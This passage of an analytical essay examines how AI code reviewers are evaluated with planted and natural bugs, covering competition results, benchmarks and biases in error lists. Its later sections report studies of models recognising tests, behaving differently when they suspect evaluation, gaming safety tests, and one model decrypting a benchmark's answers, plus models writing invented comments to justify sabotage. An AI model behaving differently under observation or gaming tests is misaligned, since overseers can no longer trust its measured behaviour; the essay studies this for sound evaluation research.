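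In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, the systems of seven teams worked for about 143 hours without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), they found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities, or 86%, and patched 43, or 68%. These are combined results, so a vulnerability counts as found if any of the seven systems found it. Even the people who plant vulnerabilities can miscount them. DARPA first announced that there were 70, which would have made the share found 77%, and later corrected the number.

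The systems also found real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 22 planted vulnerabilities and one real bug, in the SQLite3 database (DARPA, 2024). For the final, DARPA initially counted 18 real ones. *SoK*, which is based on the competition's records, counts 25 in ten projects, 12 of them patched (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026). Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, gives 27, all of which outside engineers reproduced.

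A bug that could be reproduced was not always worth reporting. Some projects had fixed theirs before the engineers got to them, and OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously tests open-source programs with generated inputs, had already found one. Others were not security problems by the project's own rules. Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, warns users to expect any type of exception, so a document that merely causes one does not count as a vulnerability. An experimenter has to decide in advance which of these bugs count as finds.

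Two of the real bugs were in a tool for converting healthcare data and a monitoring system called HertzBeat, neither of which had any planted vulnerabilities. The organisers had included eight such projects so that the systems could look for real bugs in them. If they had assumed these projects were free of bugs and counted every report on them as a false alarm, they would have penalised the systems for two correct reports.

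They avoided this by accepting a working crash input as proof of any vulnerability, planted or not. Inputs that didn't work counted against a system's accuracy. The organisers multiplied a system's score on each project by 1 − (1 − *r*)^4, where *r* is the share of its submissions that were accurate. A system lost almost nothing at 90% accuracy, about 6% of its score at 50%, and 41% at 20%. This tolerates some mistakes but penalises submitting everything. The penalty also decided second place. Theori had about 227 points before penalties and Trail of Bits 220, but Theori lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions and finished third.

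Proof by crash also has limits. One vulnerability crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that tried each input once threw away valid proofs. The lack of a crash also can't show that there is no bug. The organisers sent out 13 security alerts, five of them false, and asked which were valid. Three systems confirmed an alert mainly by matching it to a crash they had already produced, so they couldn't refute the false ones. Two others relied on a language model's judgement and could assess all 13. One got ten right and the other got nine.

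Counting bugs is also harder than counting reports. One system produced more than 1,200 crashing inputs for a single planted vulnerability before it ran out of resources and crashed. Some systems had the opposite problem with shadowsocks-libev, a networking tool. The answer key listed five vulnerabilities that were the same mistake at different lines of one long function, and these systems treated them as duplicates and reported too few. A programmer might well treat them as duplicates too, since one careful repair can fix all five.

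Misses need to be interpreted as carefully as finds. The systems from Trail of Bits and Theori stopped working after the third and fourth of the competition's seven phases. Their misses after that are evidence of poor reliability, which matters to users, but not of poor skill at finding bugs. Zhang and colleagues found that an ordinary fuzzer, run under ideal conditions, could find 34 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities, including some that the teams' systems missed because of set-up problems.

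The competition is also a good test of Mills's formula. The systems found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities and 25 real ones, so the formula gives 25 × 63/54 ≈ 29 real vulnerabilities in all. That would leave only four unfound in what DARPA describes as 54 million lines of code, which is hard to believe. Thirty of the planted vulnerabilities were in small code changes that the systems had been told to examine, whereas a real one could be anywhere. OSS-Fuzz had also been testing many of these projects already, which tends to remove the real bugs that are easiest to trigger. The real vulnerabilities that remained were therefore very probably harder to find than the planted ones, and the formula cannot account for that difference.

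### Finding more bugs and making more noise

Any reviewer can raise its recall by reporting more, so it is useful to measure how many bad reports come with each additional find. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measured this with natural bugs from large Python projects. Like Yang and colleagues, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues had an agent review the code change that introduced each bug. A judging model then classified each of the agent's comments as a hit on the known bug, a valid suggestion about something else, or noise (a false, irrelevant or trivial comment).

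The researchers compared an agent that reviews each change once with a "Reflexion" agent, which goes back over its own review to look for bugs it missed. They ran each agent on two OpenAI models from 2025. The table covers the 174 changes they had checked by hand. The last column is calculated from their published rates.

| Agent and model | Recall | Precision against the key | Hits and valid suggestions | Noise comments per change |
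|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single review, GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 3.6% | 83.6% | 1.2 |
| Reflexion, GPT-5.2 | 32.8% | 5.1% | 66.1% | 2.2 |
| Single review, GPT-5-mini | 18.4% | 3.5% | 74.3% | 1.3 |
| Reflexion, GPT-5-mini | 27.6% | 3.2% | 47.7% | 4.5 |

Precision against the key is very low because each change has only one known bug and the agents made five to nine comments on it. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that their key may not list every problem in a change. With GPT-5.2, precision against the key rises when the agent goes back over its review, even though the share of useful comments falls from 84% to 66%.

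By looking again, GPT-5.2 found ten more known bugs over the 174 changes but added about 160 noise comments, or 16 for each extra bug. The smaller model found 16 more bugs and added about 550 noise comments, or roughly 35 for each. Pereira and colleagues suggest that the smaller model has trouble concluding that there is nothing more to find, so it makes something up when told to keep looking.

Sixteen useless comments for each extra bug found may be acceptable in a security audit, and Pereira and colleagues recommend the second agent for that kind of work. That ratio probably isn't acceptable in daily review, where developers soon stop reading a tool that is often wrong. The exact figures are uncertain because a single model classified the comments as valid or noise. If it classified plausible but wrong comments as valid, the number of useless comments per extra bug was higher than reported.

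## Where lists of natural errors come from

An experimenter who wants to learn whether planted errors resemble natural ones needs natural errors to compare them with. An error counts as natural because of how it arose, whether or not anyone finds it. But lists include only errors that somebody noticed or that made a test fail, so they leave out the natural errors that nobody detected.

Natural errors also vary, from a student's slip in a ten-line exercise to an expert's mistake in an operating system. A planted error may resemble one and not the other, so it matters who made the errors on a list and who found them.

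### Bugs that developers fixed

Yang and colleagues took their natural bugs from project history, as did Pereira and colleagues. A fix in that history is good evidence that the bug was real and that somebody cared about it. But developers mostly fix bugs that cause visible problems, so a list built this way may miss a function that silently returns a slightly wrong number.

Old bugs may also be in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with tests, was the standard benchmark for coding models for 18 months. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports that use of SWE-bench Verified ended in February 2026, after frontier models turned out to reproduce the reference fixes word for word. A reviewer that remembers a fix also knows where the bug was, an advantage it doesn't have with a bug planted in new code.

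Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues collect fixes as developers make them. Every day they gather GitHub *pull requests* (proposed changes to a project's code) that an AI review tool has commented on. A language model identifies what the tool suggested and what the developer changed afterwards. A suggestion the developer acted on counts as a find, and a problem the developer fixed without a suggestion counts as a miss. By late 2026, the model had processed more than 500,000 pull requests reviewed by 18 tools.

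There is a lot of data, but the developers' behaviour is hard to interpret. In more than half of the pull requests, no human did anything after the tool's review, and the researchers' usual filters keep only 41% of the data. A developer may also agree with a comment but leave the code unchanged because other work is more urgent.

Measuring recall this way also tends to overstate it. Developers are more likely to fix a problem once a tool has pointed it out, so a tool's reports affect which errors end up on the list it is scored against. An error that both the tool and the developer overlook is left off the list, so it doesn't lower the tool's measured recall.

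### Problems that human reviewers raised

Review comments supply another list, which includes problems that developers dealt with before they did damage. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) collected engineers' comments on 350 pull requests and tested eight models on a sample of 100. When the models saw a summary and the changed lines, they raised 21% to 31% of the issues that people had flagged, according to the results table, though the abstract gives the range as 15% to 31%.

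Kumar concludes that AI review remains far below human expert performance, but the experiment has no human score to compare with. The models were scored against the original reviewers' comments, so those reviewers would get 100% whatever they had missed. Kumar estimates from earlier literature that a second human reviewer might raise 50% to 70% of the issues, which would still be well above the models. But the test handicapped the models by showing them only about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) per pull request and telling them to aim for four to six issues, however many the engineers had raised. The strongest models tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3, are also well behind current ones.

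Kumar also kept only pull requests with at least two substantive human comments, which excludes every change that reviewers approved with little or no comment. Those changes may well contain the errors that an overseer most needs to know about. The evidence for the problem was in the changed lines in 232 of the 350 pull requests, and in other files that depend on those lines in only 43. This may be because few errors span several files or because reviewers seldom open the other files, and it's impossible to tell which from the comments.

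Kumar allows for gaps in the list by scoring a model's correct observation as "plausible", rather than as an invention, when no human made the same observation.

Comments can also be wrong, so experimenters need to check them. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examines reviews of the instruction files that guide coding agents. Two people checked 1,987 substantive comments by looking at whether the author later changed the passage, how the author replied, and whether the claim was true. They kept 1,962. Such checks remove false entries but can't add problems the reviewers missed.

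Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, turned human comments into tests. They started with 1,313 comments, from which a language model picked out 595 that raised a specific, verifiable issue. For 481 of these, a model wrote a test that fails on the original code and passes once the issue is fixed. The researchers then gave each human comment to a coding agent and kept the 234 issues it could resolve. This last step makes the benchmark fairer, because a failure is less likely to be the coding agent's fault. It also discards more than half of the testable issues, presumably including many of the hardest to repair.

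The researchers score a review tool by giving its comments to the same coding agent and checking which tests then pass. With Claude Code's comments, 32.1% of the tests passed, and with Codex's, 20.1%, though Claude Code made about four times as many comments. The four tools together resolved 41.5%. But when two people read 92 of the tools' comments, from six pull requests, they judged 77 to be useful. The tools had often raised valid problems that the human reviewers hadn't.

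Some of the misses are disagreements about how to fix a problem. In one pull request, a human reviewer wanted a text field limited to 200 characters replaced with an unlimited type. Claude Code objected to the same limit but suggested raising it to 400 or documenting it. The test checks the source code for the unlimited type, so Claude Code got no credit.

Experts can review the code afresh instead of relying on old comments, but they don't produce a complete list either. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues also maintain an expert list of 136 issues in 50 pull requests. Different people have reviewed these pull requests several times, and each review has found real issues that the previous one missed, with no sign that there are few left to find.

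The choice between two lists of natural errors can change which tool looks best. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues ranked 11 tools against both the experts' list and a list of what developers fixed. The two rankings by precision were similar (correlation 0.69), though with only 11 tools the margin of error is wide (0.12 to 0.94). The rankings by F1 score, which also takes recall into account, were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

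### Findings pooled from review tools

Experimenters can fill gaps in a list of errors by combining sources. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) presents a GitHub benchmark whose answer key draws on more than one source. If one source is a review tool, however, the key favours that tool even when every entry is true.

Suppose some code contains 100 errors, and two tools each find 50 of them, including 25 that both find. Pooling their findings gives an answer key with 75 entries, on which each tool scores 50/75, or 67%. A third tool that also finds half the errors but had no part in making the key would score about 50%. Readers of a pooled benchmark therefore need to know how much of the key each tool supplied, especially when the publisher has its own tool, as GitHub does with Copilot. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues cite an observation that every vendor that publishes a code-review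 benchmark wins it. Their team includes people from two companies whose tools they rank.

Pooling is still a good way to find errors missing from a list. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues took comments from 20 tools and grouped those that matched nothing on the experts' list. In 41 cases, at least three unrelated tools had raised the same concern. Many of these concerns were about real bugs, including an off-by-one error that ten tools reported and a security hole that five reported. Others were trivial. Tools with similar training may also make the same false objection, so agreement alone doesn't prove that a bug is real.

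All 20 tools missed six issues on the experts' list. Four of the six were minor matters of style, though entries that show what every tool misses could have been the most valuable. At least three other entries were wrong or debatable. In one, the experts counted an empty method as an error, although its author had left it empty on purpose.

Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues argue that the gaps in the list make the tools' precision look too low and their recall too high. They are clearly right about precision, because a tool that reports a real issue missing from the list is counted as raising a false alarm. Recall looks too high only if the tools find the missing issues less often than the listed ones. That is plausible for issues that nobody has noticed yet, but less so for a bug that half of the tools reported.

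Results from several benchmarks are not necessarily independent evidence. According to Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks*, tests from three companies, Greptile, Augment and Martian, all derive from the same collection of 50 pull requests. A tool that does well on all three may just suit that collection.

### Model-written code that fails its tests

An experimenter can also collect natural errors by running tests on code that a model wrote and keeping the failures. This provides as many new errors as the experimenter needs, made by the kind of model that an overseer will have to check. But the list misses any error that the tests don't detect, and some failures, like many in Dong's experiment, are due more to a vague task description than to a bug.

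Code can pass its tests and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 pull requests written by AI and would have rejected many that had passed the automatic tests. They could object that the main function didn't work, the change broke other code, or the code was of poor quality. A list of errors based on test failures omits any such problems in code that passes.

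The tests in the *Code Review Agent Benchmark* suggest that this gap may be large. Of the 234 issues, all chosen because a test could check them, only 42 have a test that runs the code. The tests for the other 192 inspect the source text or the program's interface. Better tests might catch some of those issues by running the program, but many are about how the code is written and would never cause a failure.

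### Why caught errors mislead

All of these lists contain only errors that someone or something caught, so they can underrepresent subtle errors. Suppose a batch of code contains 60 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 95% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. Their list will contain 57 obvious errors and 8 subtle ones, so subtle errors will make up about 12% of the list, compared with 40% of the errors in the code.

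| | Obvious | Subtle | Total | Share that are subtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 60 | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Caught | 57 | 8 | 65 | 12% |
| Still in the code | 3 | 32 | 35 | 91% |

The 65 caught errors go onto the list. An overseer who takes over the code has to find the other 35, which are almost the opposite of the listed ones.

Suppose an experimenter uses the list to choose between two AI reviewers. Reviewer A resembles the original reviewers, catching 95% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones. Reviewer B catches 70% of obvious errors and 60% of subtle ones. Assume that the obvious errors on the list are no easier to catch than other obvious errors, and that the same holds for the subtle ones.

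| | Recall on the 65 caught errors | Recall on the 35 still in the code | Recall on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 86% | 26% | 65% |
| Reviewer B | 69% | 61% | 66% |

A scores much higher than B on the list, but B would find more than twice as many of the remaining errors. Overall they are almost equally good. Adding more errors of the same sort to the list would only make the experimenter more confident in the wrong choice.

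The numbers are invented, and real errors don't fall neatly into two groups. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, the best agent's recall was only about 15 percentage points lower on bugs that had escaped the first review. But somebody had found those bugs later, so the agent might do worse on bugs that nobody has found. OpenAI tested CriticGPT on bugs that human raters had noticed in ChatGPT's answers, which have the same bias.

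Planting errors can avoid this bias, because the experimenter can include as many subtle errors as the overseer is likely to face. But it is hard to know how many that is and what they look like, because the lists are missing the natural errors needed to work this out.

### What the planted errors stand for

The right comparison also depends on when the overseer sees the work. An overseer who checks it first faces the honest mistakes of people and models before any have been caught, which in the example means all 100 errors. Undoing old fixes is a reasonable way to imitate these mistakes, and so is training a model on people's rejected programs, as Szalontai and colleagues did. Mechanical edits can imitate slips such as a wrong comparison operator, but not a misunderstanding of what the program is for.

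An overseer at the end of the process faces the mistakes that earlier reviews missed. If a second, independent review as good as the first covered the 35 remaining errors, about 26 would be left, and on average fewer than one of those would be obvious. Training on human ratings can have a similar effect, since it teaches a model to avoid only the errors that raters notice.

Mistakes that survive in real work have passed some check, and some experimenters imitate this by filtering their planted errors. OpenAI's contractors were supposed to keep bugs that a critic sometimes missed, and Xi and colleagues discarded the errors that a model could find in its own altered papers. The bugs in Wei and colleagues' self-play get past a deliberately weakened set of tests. But these may be the wrong checks, since a bug that one language model misses might be obvious to the engineer who reviews the code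 next. A closer imitation would put the planted errors through the tests and reviews that the team's real code has to pass, keep those that get through, and use a separate hidden test to prove that each one does harm.

Flaws that a person or model has deliberately concealed are a third group. The closest stand-in for them is probably errors that people plant to mislead the reviewer, like the false summaries in OpenAI's 2022 experiment.

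### Errors made by people and by models

As models write more of the code, lists of human bugs may become less relevant to the errors overseers see. *Tricky²* (Granger, Khati and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies which found that AI code was simpler but more prone to unused structures, invented details and serious security holes, while human code was more complex and harder to maintain. Those studies date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may make different mistakes.

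Granger and colleagues wanted to study programs that contain errors from both people and models. They began with 3,043 faulty programs that people had submitted to programming contests and 1,361 corrected ones. They told two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, to add exactly one bug to each program, chosen from five broad types such as loop errors and faulty conditions. This gave 11,851 faulty programs, some with a human bug, some with a model's and some with both.

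The models' bugs count as planted errors here because the models made them on request. Granger and colleagues say that natural ones would be more realistic, but that too little code comes with a reliable record of whether a person or a model wrote it. They checked only that the altered programs were free of syntax and compilation errors, so some of the added "bugs" may have no effect. *Tricky²* compares people's natural errors with models' planted ones, so any difference between the two groups could come from the planting.

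In a small trial on 135 of the harder programs, a model repaired programs with both human and model bugs less often than programs with only one kind, and it repaired none of the 15 C++ programs with both. Granger and colleagues suggest that human and model errors interact in ways that make them harder to fix. But the programs with both kinds also have an extra bug, which by itself makes a full repair less likely, as in BuggyMLE. If a model had an independent 40% chance of fixing each bug, it would fail on all 15 C++ programs about 7% of the time. To test for an interaction, the researchers would also need programs with two human bugs each.

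## Whether planted errors look planted

Planted errors can resemble natural ones in four ways, and an experimenter who calls an error "realistic" may mean any of them:

- They look alike if a judge who sees both can't tell which ones somebody planted.
- They are equally hard to find if reviewers have the same recall on both.
- They are of the same kinds in the same proportions if, for example, misread requirements make up a tenth of each set.
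- They rank reviewers in the same order if the reviewers that do best on one set also do best on the other.

Any of these can hold without the others. The line `if first_day <= order.day < last_day:` looks like a slip that any programmer might make, but a test made of a hundred such slips would contain no misread requirements. An error that looks natural can also be easier to find than a real one. When twelve models reviewed the same 42 hardware designs for *RTLReviewBench*, they missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews but the mutant in only 9 of 504, even though a flipped comparison is an ordinary mistake. An experimenter can match the average recall on natural errors by mixing very easy and very hard planted errors, even if every planted error looks artificial. The models that Kwok and colleagues tested ranked in the same order on planted faults and real incidents, even though some did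 far better on one than on the other.

Appearance is the easiest of these to test, since it takes only a judge and some errors of each sort.

### A blind comparison in Java

*WitnessGym* includes a careful test of appearance. The benchmark's main purpose is to find out whether coding agents can prove that a reported bug is real by writing a test that exposes it. The researchers made 1,300 cases from six Java projects as follows:

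1. Software records which functions one of the project's existing tests runs.
2. A coding agent, Claude Code, plants a bug in one of those functions. The bug belongs to one of ten types, such as an inverted condition or an item left out of a count.
3. A script rebuilds the project and reruns the test, which must pass on the original code and fail on the altered code. The agent gets up to three attempts.
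4. The agent rewrites the surrounding code between one and ten times without repairing the bug, for example by moving part of a calculation into a separate function. The script reruns the test after every rewrite.

About 63% of the candidates passed these checks, and the whole collection cost roughly $16,500. The agent had instructions to keep each bug localised, realistic and in the project's style.

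To see whether the agent had managed this, the researchers paired 700 of the planted bugs with 700 bugs from the projects' own histories, matched by project and edit size. They reversed the historical fixes so that every example turned working code into faulty code. They also gave all the examples the same format and withheld the developers' notes on each change. Two models, GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then judged the changes independently. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the positions swapped, and picked the more realistic change. It also saw each change alone three times and estimated how likely the bug was to be planted.

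A judge that can't spot any planted bug would also score about 50%. So the researchers took 100 of the pairs and added obvious artefacts to the planted bugs, such as needless helper functions and unnatural comments. The table shows how often each judge was right. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals, except in the last row, where they are 95%.

| Task | GPT-5.6-Terra | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
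| Pick the historical bug from a pair | 51.6% (49.1–54.2) | 52.1% (49.6–54.6) |
| Label a single bug as planted or historical | 51.7% (50.1–53.4) | 52.1% (50.5–53.7) |
| Pick the historical bug when the planted one has obvious artefacts | 92.0% (87.0–96.0) | 84.5% (78.5–89.5) |

A result near 50% may only mean that a study was too small to detect a difference. The researchers therefore required the whole 90% interval to lie between 45% and 55%, and both judges' results met this standard on pairs and on single bugs. For single bugs, the intervals lie just above 50%, so planted bugs may still be slightly recognizable.

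When the researchers swapped the positions, GPT-5.6-Terra made the same choice in 68% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64%, so the judges were not simply guessing. But these consistent choices were wrong nearly as often as they were right. The published rates imply that GPT-5.6-Terra chose the historical bug both times in 251 pairs and the planted bug both times in 228. The features it used to pick the real bug were almost unrelated to whether a bug was historical or planted.

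The study used only Java code, and no people took part. Claude Sonnet 4.5 planted the bugs and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was one of the judges, so the two may overlook the same things. The judges saw each change on its own, whereas a developer who knows the project might notice that a new function serves no purpose in it.

Matching the bugs by size may hide another clue, the length of the change. In one subset of the benchmark, the average planted change grew from 65 lines after one rewrite to 244 after ten. If historical bugs usually come in shorter changes, a judge who saw samples that weren't matched by size could use length to tell the two apart. The researchers say their result doesn't show that planted and historical bugs have the same overall distribution, so it doesn't settle whether they are of the same kinds.

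### People as judges

Studies with human judges are smaller. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 people with Python experience labelled bugs as real or synthetic after seeing the faulty code, its fix and the error log. They were right in 55% of 377 answers. If the answers are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 50% to 60%, so the judges did at most slightly better than chance. They tended to answer "real", and did so for 65% of the real bugs and 55% of the synthetic ones.

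*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) also reports no evidence that experts could reliably tell its planted bugs from natural ones. This finding is weaker than the one in *WitnessGym*, where the intervals are narrow enough to rule out a large difference for those two judges.

These results apply to carefully made bugs. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) reports that a model trained to reverse real fixes produces more realistic bugs than a model that is only told to write a bug.

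### Traces of planting

An error that looks natural can still come with a giveaway. If the experimenter who altered `sales_between` also adds the comment "last day left out to avoid counting it twice", the comment draws attention to the altered line and makes the error easier to find. It may also persuade a reviewer that the change was deliberate, in which case the test partly measures how readily the reviewer believes comments. Models that plant bugs do write such excuses. Wu and colleagues show open sabotage, with invented comments to justify it, among the BuggyMLE bugs that a model had rated least realistic.

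A hidden fact can look planted because it doesn't fit the surrounding text. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) describes a needle-in-a-haystack test of Claude 3 Opus in which the hidden sentence said that figs, prosciutto and goat cheese made the most delicious pizza topping. The model quoted the sentence correctly, then wrote that it didn't fit with documents about programming languages, startups and finding work one loves, and that it might have been put there "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

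Claude 3 Opus found the inserted sentences 99.4% of the time on average, so its suspicion evidently did not stop it from answering. But a sentence about pizza is out of place among essays on startups, so a model could find it by looking for whatever doesn't belong. That method wouldn't help it find a changed delivery date among four hundred ordinary emails. Anthropic warned at the time that the task's contrived nature might become a limitation as models improved.

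Whole scenarios can also look made up. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4 Pro noted while thinking that its scenario was probably fictional. A test's difficulty can be another clue. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search test and decrypted the answers. According to The Decoder, the model became suspicious after its searches had failed.

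Experimenters can delete comments and choose facts that fit the documents, but they can't be sure they have removed every sign that an error or fact was planted. For instance, OpenAI's experiment with detectors for tampered code couldn't determine whether signs of editing remained.

### Can models tell that they are in a test?

A trace that points to the error inflates the score directly. Many researchers worry about a less direct effect, which they describe with this argument:

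1. The model can tell that it is in a test.
2. It then behaves differently from how it behaves in ordinary work.
3. Its score therefore doesn't carry over to ordinary work.

There is good evidence that models can often recognise tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. Two of the tests were private to OpenAI, so the model can't have relied only on remembering published questions. Its reasoning mostly cited the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`.

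The comparison makes recognition look somewhat easier than it is. The real conversations came from ChatGPT and excluded Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so on coding tests the model may partly have been distinguishing programming tasks from chat. It was also asked directly, whereas a model at work has to raise the question unprompted.

Other methods also suggest that models can tell tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity) to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. In all six models studied, the best probe scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that the models' internal activity differs between the two kinds of prompt, but not that the models use the difference.

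A model may notice that it is being tested without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned unprompted that it was being tested only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

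Recognising a test is different from recognising a planted error. A request to review one isolated function and report any bugs in a fixed format looks like a test even if the bug is real. The *WitnessGym* judges couldn't tell planted bugs from historical ones, even though they knew that was their task. Making the errors look more natural may therefore do little to hide the test unless the task around them also looks like ordinary work.

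### Does recognition change behaviour?

It is less clear whether recognition changes behaviour, and most of the evidence comes from tests of good conduct. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied OpenAI's o3 model during a stage of training that included no such tests. Over that stage, the share of good-conduct tests in which o3's reasoning mentioned a test of good conduct rose from 2% to 20.6%. Earlier work had found that this reasoning influences how often o3 misbehaves. But reasoning about graders and oversight accompanies both good and bad behaviour, and in many of the tests o3 misbehaved at least as often as before.

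The effect may be growing. In a quick experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempts them to cheat. Adding a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%. Cheating by Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single environment.

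Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found no significant change in performance when they only told agents that they were in an evaluation. When they also named an objective for the evaluation, performance rose substantially if the objective was right and fell substantially if it was wrong. This may partly explain the result for Fable 5.2, since a line about measuring behaviour gives some indication of the objective. All six models in the study also did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real situations, so even if models behave differently in tests, they don't always behave better.

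Anthropic has estimated how often recognising a test affects its models' decisions. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a judging model concluded from internal readings that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a substantive choice. For three other Claude models, the figures were between 32% and 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for giving almost no indication of how much the behaviour changed or in which direction, which anyone would need to know to correct a score for the effect.

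None of these studies measured how well a model finds errors. A model can choose not to cheat, whereas finding errors depends partly on whether it is able to understand the code. It also depends heavily on how hard the model looks, which the model can choose. In the tests on astrophysics papers, Claude Code found more than twice as many planted errors with detailed instructions as with a one-sentence request. A reviewer that checks more thoroughly when it suspects a test could therefore score far above its usual level.

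Williams and colleagues found reasoning about scoring or oversight in 29% of GPT-5.2's runs on the coding test SWE-bench and 17% of its runs on a private coding test, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. A reviewer that infers it is scored only on recall might list every error it suspects, but no experiment here shows that models do this.

### Does the score carry over?

A score may still be useful for some purposes even if recognition has changed it. If every reviewer tries a little harder in tests, all the recall figures will be too high but the ranking may be correct. Airport screeners' scores on projected threats predicted their results in covert tests, although screeners had found some of the images unrealistic. The risk with models is that some respond to a test much more than others do. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 with or without the extra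 line, but the line widened the gap from 23 percentage points to 46.

The surest way to keep a test from looking like one is to put it inside ordinary work. Williams and colleagues took real conversations and had a model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the resulting conversations as tests, about the same share as for real conversations.

They also worked on agents, whose tools need something to act on. A second model imitated the tools' responses, and a judge tried to tell each imitation from a real run. The judge mistook the imitation for the real run in 11.6% of cases at first. That rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the imitating model could use

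- the original conversation,
- a copy of the code from the time,
- a database of past tool responses, and
- read-only access to network services.

An experimenter could plant an error in a setting like this and give the agent an ordinary request, so that neither the task nor its surroundings reveal the test.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, compared hidden and open tests of radiologists. They slipped 100 old mammograms, half showing cancer, into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. They missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. The false alarm rate was 20% in normal screening and 27% in the study session, a difference that could be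 due to chance.

The cancers were real and the same in both settings, so the difference can't come from how the targets looked. But the open test differed in two ways. The radiologists knew they were in a study, and half the cases showed cancer instead of about 1%. Evans and colleagues attribute the result mainly to how common the cancers were. They doubt that motivation explains it, because radiologists should try harder for what they believe are real patients. Either way, the open test would have made the radiologists look much better than they were at work.

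### Telling the reviewer that there is an error

Some experimenters tell the model that an error is present. The instructions in *An Empirical Evaluation of Locally Deployed LLMs for Bug Detection* (2026) state that the function contains a bug. This was meant to focus the test on whether a model can identify and explain the bug, and to stop models from simply answering that the code is fine.

Knowing that a function contains exactly one error changes the reviewer's task. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that the comparison in `sales_between` is wrong and finds nothing more suspicious. In ordinary work, it might not mention the comparison. If it knows there is exactly one error, the comparison is its best guess, so it names that line and gets credit. Its recall goes up, although it understands the code no better. If it were told the same thing about a correct function, it would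 probably name a line there too, but a test in which every function has a bug can't reveal this.

Experiments with people show that expectations alone can have this effect. Caruso and colleagues describe work in which researchers falsely told participants that they had missed targets. The participants became more willing to report a target and found more of the real ones, although targets were as rare as before.

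Models respond less predictably. According to *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026), telling model reviewers that code is buggy has irregular effects on their false alarms, while telling them it is bug-free sharply reduces the share of known flaws they detect. The second effect matters in ordinary work because the person or agent submitting a change usually describes it as correct. To learn how a reviewer will perform in those conditions, an experimenter should include such a description with each planted error and use the same wording for sound code.

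## Whether planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones

The oldest argument for planting errors comes from software testing and doesn't require the errors to look natural. In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) observed that tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too, which they called the coupling effect. If it holds, a programmer can judge a set of tests by how many planted errors it detects, even if the program's real faults look nothing like them.

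In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues assume that a program's author was a competent programmer who understood the task, so the program is close to correct even when it is wrong. Testers need this assumption because they want a small set of inputs such that any program that handles them correctly is correct on every input. No such set works for every conceivable program, because a program could store the right answers to exactly those inputs and get everything else wrong. The assumption excludes such "pathological" programs.

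Together, the two papers suggest this argument:

1. Competent programmers write programs that are correct or nearly so.
2. The faults in such programs are therefore small slips, or combinations of them.
3. Tests that detect the small slips also detect the combinations.
4. Mutants are a fair sample of small slips.
5. Tests that detect the mutants will therefore detect most real faults.

The first premise excludes a programmer who misunderstood the task, and such misunderstandings are among the errors an overseer most needs to catch. The argument also concerns tests, which run a program and compare its output with the right answer. How plausible the code looks may sway a person or model reading it but does not affect a test's result. Evidence that mutants are good stand-ins for real faults in testing therefore applies only partly to reviewers.

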